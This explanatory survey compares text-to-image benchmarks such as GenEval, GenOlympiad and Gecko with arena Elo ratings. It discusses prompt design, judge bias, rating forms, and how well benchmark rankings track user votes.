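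Alignment prompts usually have a subject, one explicit constraint (such as a count or a position) and one supporting detail. This structure makes them easy to judge but also closer to single-skill tests. Their content comes from descriptions of photographs, not from requests.

A fresh list also makes scores hard to compare, because one week's prompts may be harder than the next's. Wang and colleagues therefore have models compete in pairs, on 15 new prompts at a time. A VQA model judges which picture better fits each prompt, and model A's share of the match is

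share = (wins + ½ × ties) / 15

Model A wins the match if its share is above 0.58, loses if it is below 0.42, and draws otherwise. Seven wins, four losses and four ties give a share of 0.60, which is a win. Six wins, four losses and five ties give 0.57, which is a draw. The system updates the models' ratings after every match, somewhat as in chess. The published score is the rating minus three times its estimated uncertainty, so that a few lucky matches can't put a newcomer on top.

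The same 12 models ranked very differently on alignment, technical quality and aesthetics. FLUX.2-klein-9B came first on alignment but ninth on aesthetics, while Z-Image-Turbo came first on technical quality and last on aesthetics. But the aesthetic ranking depends heavily on the judge, since WeGenBench put Z-Image-Turbo fifth for aesthetics among 15 open model versions. WeGenBench limits the aesthetic score of any picture with malformed objects, which may have helped a technically clean model.

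Even with new prompts, a developer could train a model on the same kinds of constraint, or reward it for pictures that the fixed judge rates highly, as developers have done with GenEval's scoring program. The ratings also show only which models are better, not how often any of them gets a prompt right.

### Perle's test of 48 photograph descriptions

In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, an August 2026 study by the company Perle, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad say that average prompts hide how models differ on "the compositionally demanding requests real users actually issue". But their prompts are descriptions that people wrote of existing photographs, which are weak grounds for a claim about real requests. A Gemini model rated about 7,000 of these descriptions for difficulty, and the researchers kept 48 that it had rated 9 out of 10, the highest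 rating it gave.

One prompt describes a car-shaped mailbox with an address on its sign, snow on both sides of the road and blurred buildings in the background on the right. Someone who wanted a picture of a novelty mailbox would be unlikely to specify the blurred buildings. MS-COCO captions have the same weakness when used as test prompts, though they are far less detailed.

For each picture, GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a list of weighted requirements and possible faults, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview decided which applied. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available, with a minimum of zero. FLUX.2's mailbox earned 44 of 54 points, missing 10 because it didn't look like a car. Penalties for broken geometry, unrequested objects and garbled lettering totaled 17, so the score was (44 − 17) / 54, or 50%.

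The judge's scoring of the sign seems inconsistent. It gave FLUX.2 full points for an address that read exactly as requested, then deducted six points for garbled or incomplete characters on the same sign. The deduction may have been for stray marks beside the address. Without the deduction, the score would have been 61%.

Gemini 3 Pro Image came first with 84.8 out of 100, followed by FLUX.2 with 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 with 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 with 63.3. About eleven doubtful deductions like that one, spread over FLUX.2's 48 pictures, would account for the gap between first and second place. Abdoli and colleagues used separate models to write and apply the requirements so that no model graded its own list. But Google's models chose the prompts and judged the pictures, and Google's image model came first. A judge's bias is much less likely to explain the gap of more than 16 points between the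 top two and the bottom two, which is reasonable evidence that Gemini and FLUX.2 handle long, detailed photo descriptions better.

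## Whether benchmark rankings match what users prefer

The usual way to check whether benchmark rankings match what users prefer is to compare them with arena rankings, which come from people's votes. The two agree fairly well about which models are strong and which are weak, but they often order the leading models differently. A company choosing an image model most needs help comparing those leading models, and the arena isn't always the better guide there.

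### How an arena turns votes into ratings

Voters on LMArena, since renamed Arena, compare two models without knowing which they are. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports millions of votes on more than 50 models and calls arena rankings the de facto gold standard for overall comparison. Developers seem to agree. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) begins its evaluation with LMArena, where the model ranked ninth in April 2026 with 1,168 points.

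Those points are an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. Every model starts with the same rating, and each vote counts as a match. The two models' ratings imply a chance that model A will win:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings before the vote. Afterwards, A's rating becomes

new R_A = R_A + K × (s − E)

where s is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

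Suppose model A has 1,600 points, model B has 1,500, and K is 64. Someone asks for three cats and a dog on the grass. The formula gives A a 64% chance of winning. If the voter picks B, A loses 64 × 0.64, or 41 points, so A falls to 1,559 and B rises to 1,541. If the voter had picked A, A would have gained only 23 points, because it was already favored to win.

With K at 64, one vote wiped out most of a 100-point lead. A site with many votes can use a much smaller K, or calculate all the ratings together from the full record of votes. Once the ratings have settled, the gap between two models translates into a win rate:

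| Rating gap | Expected wins for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 53% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |

A model 20 points behind another would still win 47 votes in 100, so many users would hardly notice the difference.

Elo ratings from different arenas are not directly comparable. *Factuality Matters* (2025), a paper on generating charts and diagrams, describes a scheme that starts every model at 1,000 and sets a minimum of 700, while other researchers start at 1,500. Ratings also depend on a model's opponents. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes an open voting site with more than 9,000 votes, reports that an imbalance of easy and hard matches can bias ratings.

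### What a vote leaves out

Arena voters also choose the prompts, and the survey warns that their mix of easy and hard requests can hide a model's systematic weaknesses. For example, in the 2022 study of laypeople's prompts, 7.2% contained a number. If arena prompts were similar, a model that lost every vote on those prompts and won half of the others would win about 46.4% of its matches and be rated only about 25 points below its rivals. That may be a fair penalty for the average visitor, but a publisher of children's counting books would want to know that the model can't draw the right number of objects.

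The attractiveness of a face can also outweigh a picture's other qualities. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank the pictures in sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. This happened whether the instructions asked about image quality or personal taste, though the effect was larger for taste.

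The researchers then used these rankings to simulate an arena with a starting rating of 1,500 and a K-factor of 64. AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of real faces that participants had found much less attractive. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that test.

The study covered only faces, and participants hadn't requested a particular image, so they had little to judge except appearance. An arena voter who asked for three cats can also check the number of cats. But attractiveness can apparently override even an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues took the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the picture to raise its score from HPSv2.1, a program trained on human preferences. A separate program rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1, and for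 one image model the average rose from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1 had learned that people prefer attractive faces, and it rewarded them even though the prompt asked for the opposite.

Careless voting seems to be a smaller problem than how little information a reasonable vote carries. Experts who reviewed 350 votes from *GenAI Arena* found about 93% of them at least vaguely reasonable. But a person who sees two wrong pictures votes for the less bad one, and Elo counts that vote like any other. The vote also doesn't show whether the person downloaded the winner, tried again or gave up. No public study seems to compare benchmark scores with whether people went on to use the pictures.

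Some companies also run arenas in which their own models compete. Alibaba built AI Arena, where its Qwen-Image model ranked third, 30 points behind the leader, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). *Z-Image* (2025), a report on another Alibaba model, describes AI Arena as independent, which is an overstatement. Whoever runs an arena decides which models and prompts to include, though Qwen-Image's third place hardly suggests that the ranking was rigged.

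### Imagen 3 on three prompt lists

Google's evaluation of Imagen 3 is useful because raters answered the same questions about the same six models on three prompt lists. The lists were GenAI-Bench, DrawBench and DALL-E 3 Eval, which consists of 170 prompts that OpenAI published with DALL-E 3. To measure overall preference, Google told raters to imagine using a tool that makes pictures from prompts and to choose the picture they would rather see. In other parts of the evaluation, raters separately chose the picture that better captured the prompt and the one that was more appealing. Google turned the choices into Elo ratings and compared every pair of models equally often, so no model gained an advantage by facing weak opponents more often.

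| Question | GenAI-Bench | DrawBench | DALL-E 3 Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Imagen 3 well ahead | Imagen 3 ahead of Stable Diffusion 3 by a smaller margin | Four models close, Imagen 3 slightly ahead |
| Match to the prompt | Imagen 3 well ahead | Imagen 3 ahead by a smaller margin | Three models about level |
| Visual appeal | Midjourney v6 just ahead of Imagen 3 | Midjourney v6 slightly further ahead | Midjourney v6 well ahead |

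The choice of prompt list changed the leader's margin from a clear win to a near tie, but which model led depended on whether raters were asked about alignment or visual appeal. Imagen 3 led clearly on alignment in GenAI-Bench, while Midjourney led on appeal in DALL-E 3 Eval.

Imagen 3's lead shrank on the shorter lists, and the reason is unclear. The number of votes doesn't explain it, because each pair of models got 2,500 ratings on every list. The prompts on the shorter lists may have been easier, so that several models got them right. The source of the DALL-E 3 pictures may also have contributed. For DrawBench and DALL-E 3 Eval, Google used pictures that OpenAI had released, but for GenAI-Bench it generated them through the public service. If OpenAI's released pictures were better than what the service produced, DALL-E 3 would have looked stronger on the two shorter lists regardless of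 the prompts.

Imagen 3 also led on the long photo descriptions, beating the second-best model by 114 points and winning 63% of direct comparisons. Its advantage was large on the longest prompts and small on some of the lists with shorter prompts, which fits the critics' view that short prompts hide differences. When Google tested an updated Imagen 3 in December 2024, it used only GenAI-Bench. This was a sensible choice because that list is the largest of the three and comes from professional designers, but the earlier version had already won easily on it.

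### How the rating form changes the winner

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, varied both the prompts and the way people rated the pictures. They used two lists of about 1,000 prompts each. A language model wrote most of the first list to test twelve skills, which the team divided into 36 sub-skills so that, for example, the counting prompts would not all ask for "1 cat". For the second list, they resampled older collections, including photo captions and some real user prompts from DiffusionDB, to cover the skills more evenly.

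People judged pictures from four models in four ways. They scored a picture from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt the picture showed, answered yes/no questions about its elements, or compared two pictures side by side. The team collected more than 100,000 ratings and counted one model as better only if the difference passed a strict statistical test.

The comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version of Imagen gives the clearest case of a reversal. The table shows which model won.

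| Rating form | Skill prompts | Resampled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Word by word | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Yes/no questions | Imagen | Imagen |
| Side by side | Imagen | Imagen |

On the resampled prompts, Stable Diffusion did better when people scored the pictures from 1 to 5 and worse when they compared them side by side. Both differences were statistically significant.

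On the skill prompts, all four forms produced the same winner, and their results agreed almost as well on the other pairs of models. This is good evidence that skill benchmarks work as measuring instruments. Wiles and colleagues suggest that skills such as color and shape are hard for a model to get right but easy for a person to check.

Agreement between rating forms is limited evidence that skill benchmarks predict what users want, because it shows that the prompts have clear answers, and many real requests don't. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters agreed well, 725 of the skill prompts remained but only 531 of the resampled ones. The prompts that cause disagreement include "a futuristic sculpture", which a user might easily type. They acknowledge that this filter may remove meaningful prompts.

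The study also found that raters agreed with one another less when they compared pictures side by side than when they checked words or answered questions. This is a reason for caution about arenas, which collect side-by-side votes, usually from one person per pair of pictures. Arenas collect a great many votes to make up for the noise, but this removes only the random part of the error. If voters share a taste for attractive faces, more votes will make the ranking more precise but not fairer.

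### Benchmark scores beside arena ratings

In *MMMG*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared nine image models' scores on four benchmarks with the models' ratings on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, where users type their own prompts. Their own benchmark, MMMG, is also a skill test. Each task targets one ability, such as drawing a snowman without a carrot nose, and they wrote strict checking instructions for each one. For DrawBench and GenAI-Bench, they used VQAScore as the judge instead of people, and they used only 400 of GenAI-Bench's 1,600 prompts.

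The table shows where each model ranks among the nine.

| Model | Arena | GenEval | DrawBench | GenAI-Bench | MMMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Imagen 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recraft V3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ideogram 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Luma Photon | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2 Image | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| DALL-E 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
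| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The benchmarks identified the best and worst models reasonably well. Each one's top model came first or second in the arena, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 was last or next to last in every ranking. A buyer who chose the winner of any of these benchmarks would have gotten a model that people liked.

The benchmark and arena rankings agree less in the middle of the table. DALL-E 3 came third on DrawBench and GenAI-Bench but eighth in the arena, probably because it followed prompts well while its pictures looked less appealing than those of newer models. Ideogram 2 came fourth in the arena but seventh on the three older benchmarks. One of its strengths is lettering, which GenEval doesn't test.

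A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Yao and colleagues report correlations with the arena of 0.46 for GenEval, 0.44 for DrawBench, 0.42 for GenAI-Bench and 0.56 for MMMG. Because MMMG has the highest correlation even though its prompts are also synthetic, they conclude that a reliable judge may matter more than realistic prompts. But the scores they print for the nine models give correlations of 0.73 for GenEval, 0.62 for both DrawBench and GenAI-Bench, and 0.68 for MMMG. By these figures GenEval is the closest to the arena, which removes most of the support for their conclusion.

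Nine models are too few to show which benchmark matches user preferences better. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to above 0.9. The models were also those of early 2025, when GenEval's prompts were already close to saturation, so the benchmark is probably even less useful to buyers comparing today's leading models.

The way an evaluator combines judgments can also matter. *GenArena* (2026) describes a test of image editing, where a model changes an existing picture. When GPT-4.1 scored each edit separately, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with LMArena's, and Nano Banana, first in the arena, came fourth. On the same instructions, when a smaller VQA model compared two edits at a time and an Elo system combined its choices, the correlation rose to 0.86. Both the judge and the method changed, so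 the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, a prompt set that looks like a poor proxy for user preferences may just have a poor scoring method.

### GenOlympiad

The GenOlympiad benchmark, published in October 2026 by Hu and colleagues, is a good test of whether odd prompts can predict users' votes, because hardly anyone would use an image generator for most of what it asks for. Its 801 prompts average 199 words and fall into nine groups, including quantity, physical consistency, lettering and spatial reasoning. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Others give the code for a piece of sheet music or the formula of a molecule and ask for the drawing.

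Each prompt has easy and hard questions. A picture that fails an easy question, such as whether it shows many dice, scores zero. Otherwise the judge asks the hard questions, such as whether the dice add up to 131. A picture that passes only some of the hard questions gets partial credit on the relaxed score and zero on the strict score.

For most hard questions, the judging program first marks up the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die or extending the line of a compass needle. A short program then does the counting or geometry. On 117 questions that needed this step, the judging program agreed with people 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when it answered directly from the picture.

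| System | Aesthetic score, out of 10 | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.61 | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5.08 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 4.62 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 5.51 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana | 2.99 | 5.5 | 15.3 |

Nano Banana Pro has the highest score among image models, 23.9, not counting GPT-6 Astra, a general model that writes code to draw the picture. The team ran its draft prompts through five image models and dropped the easy prompts, so the scores are low by design and are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are disappointed.

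The filter may also have affected the ranking. It kept a prompt only if those five models did badly enough on it, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this could lower the five models' scores. The five included GPT-Image-2 but not Nano Banana Pro, and GPT-Image-2's strict score of 10.2 was less than half of Nano Banana Pro's. On the Chinese prompts in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, which didn't select its prompts this way, GPT-Image-2 came first and Nano Banana Pro fourth.

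Hu and colleagues compared GenOlympiad's relaxed scores with ratings from three arenas (LMArena, Image Arena and Design Arena) and found a strong correlation, though they had not aimed for one. The main exception was Nano Banana Pro, which came first on GenOlympiad but had only middling ranks in the three arenas.

The comparison with nine models showed a similar pattern. The correlation is evidence that a benchmark can track votes without imitating users' requests, presumably because better training tends to improve many abilities at once. But the models in the study range from a Sana model with 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 1.2 on the strict measure, to the best commercial systems. Almost any sensible test would put models this different in roughly the right order, and this alone can produce a strong correlation. A buyer who used the benchmark to choose among the commercial systems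 would have picked Nano Banana Pro, which arena voters liked less than several of its rivals.

### The dispute over skill tests as proxies

Defenders of skill tests point out that they require few resources and are repeatable. GenEval needs no human raters, while Google's human comparison of six models took more than 366,000 ratings. The newer tests require more resources. GenOlympiad's judge makes about 60 calls to a VQA model for each picture, or nearly 48,000 for each image model it grades.

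Total benchmark scores are fairly repeatable. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2.5 twice, its strict score was 14.9 and then 14.2. The scores for separate skills moved more, and the one for symbols such as circuits and molecules fell from 20.5 to 13.5. This slightly weakens the defenders' case, because they value the separate skill scores most. A repeatable score can also be wrong if the judge keeps making the same mistake, as GenEval's detector does.

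A better argument for skill tests is that they help developers find what to fix, which an arena rating does not. On GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 had similar strict scores, 10.2 and 12.4, but GPT-Image-2 scored much higher on symbols (17.5 against 6.6) and Nano Banana 2 on prompts that need a calculation (16.2 against 5.6). That difference matters to someone who draws circuit diagrams, even if arena voters rate the two models the same. For a buyer with a narrow need, the right skill score can be a better proxy than a general vote.

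Defenders add that the tests' creators meant them as probes. That is true of DrawBench, but it doesn't excuse developers who quote the scores as proof of overall quality, and some developers have stopped doing so. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an open image model, classifies GenEval and DPG-Bench as "legacy diagnostic benchmarks" because their rankings can diverge substantially from human preference and their scores are nearly saturated.

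Critics say that skill tests reward things users seldom ask for. Arena evidence suggests that this matters less for separating strong models from weak ones than for ordering the leaders. *Qwen-Image-Bench* criticizes short prompts because they often reflect vague requests and test only one narrow aspect, yet half of its own prompts are short, on the grounds that novice users prefer brief descriptions. Short prompts are realistic enough, and the criticism applies more to prompts that are kept simple so that a detector can grade them.

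The omissions are harder to defend. GenEval and GenOlympiad's main scores leave out style and beauty, and neither covers editing, which many people now use. On *Qwen-Image-Bench*, the 18 models differed far more on creative tasks such as posters and storyboards than on basic image quality, so a test without creative tasks misses much of what separates them. Someone who chose a model for illustration by GenOlympiad's strict score would pick GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing a web page. Astra's aesthetic score was level with Seedream 5.0 Pro's but well below GPT-Image-2.5's.

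A skill test arguably doesn't have to measure everything, since a buyer can read its alignment score next to an arena rating. The two partly make up for each other's gaps, because arena ratings reflect looks and whatever else voters care about, while skill tests can reveal missing abilities that voters rarely notice. This works only if the buyer looks at both, and a single headline number makes that less likely.

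Critics are right that published prompts invite tuning, since some models have been trained on GenEval's own scoring program. But developers can tune for votes too. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes extra training that brought a version of Ideogram 4 to 1,223.5 points on LMArena. That was the highest rating of any open model there, 19.5 points above the previous best, another version of Ideogram 4.

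Tuning a model to GenEval can be worse for users than tuning it to an arena. A model trained on GenEval's detector may only learn to draw objects that the detector recognizes, which doesn't help people. To rise in an arena, a model has to make pictures that voters prefer on prompts it hasn't seen, so its users probably gain something, even if part of the gain is prettier faces. However, a gap of 19.5 points means that the newly trained model would win only about 53 votes in 100 against the old one.
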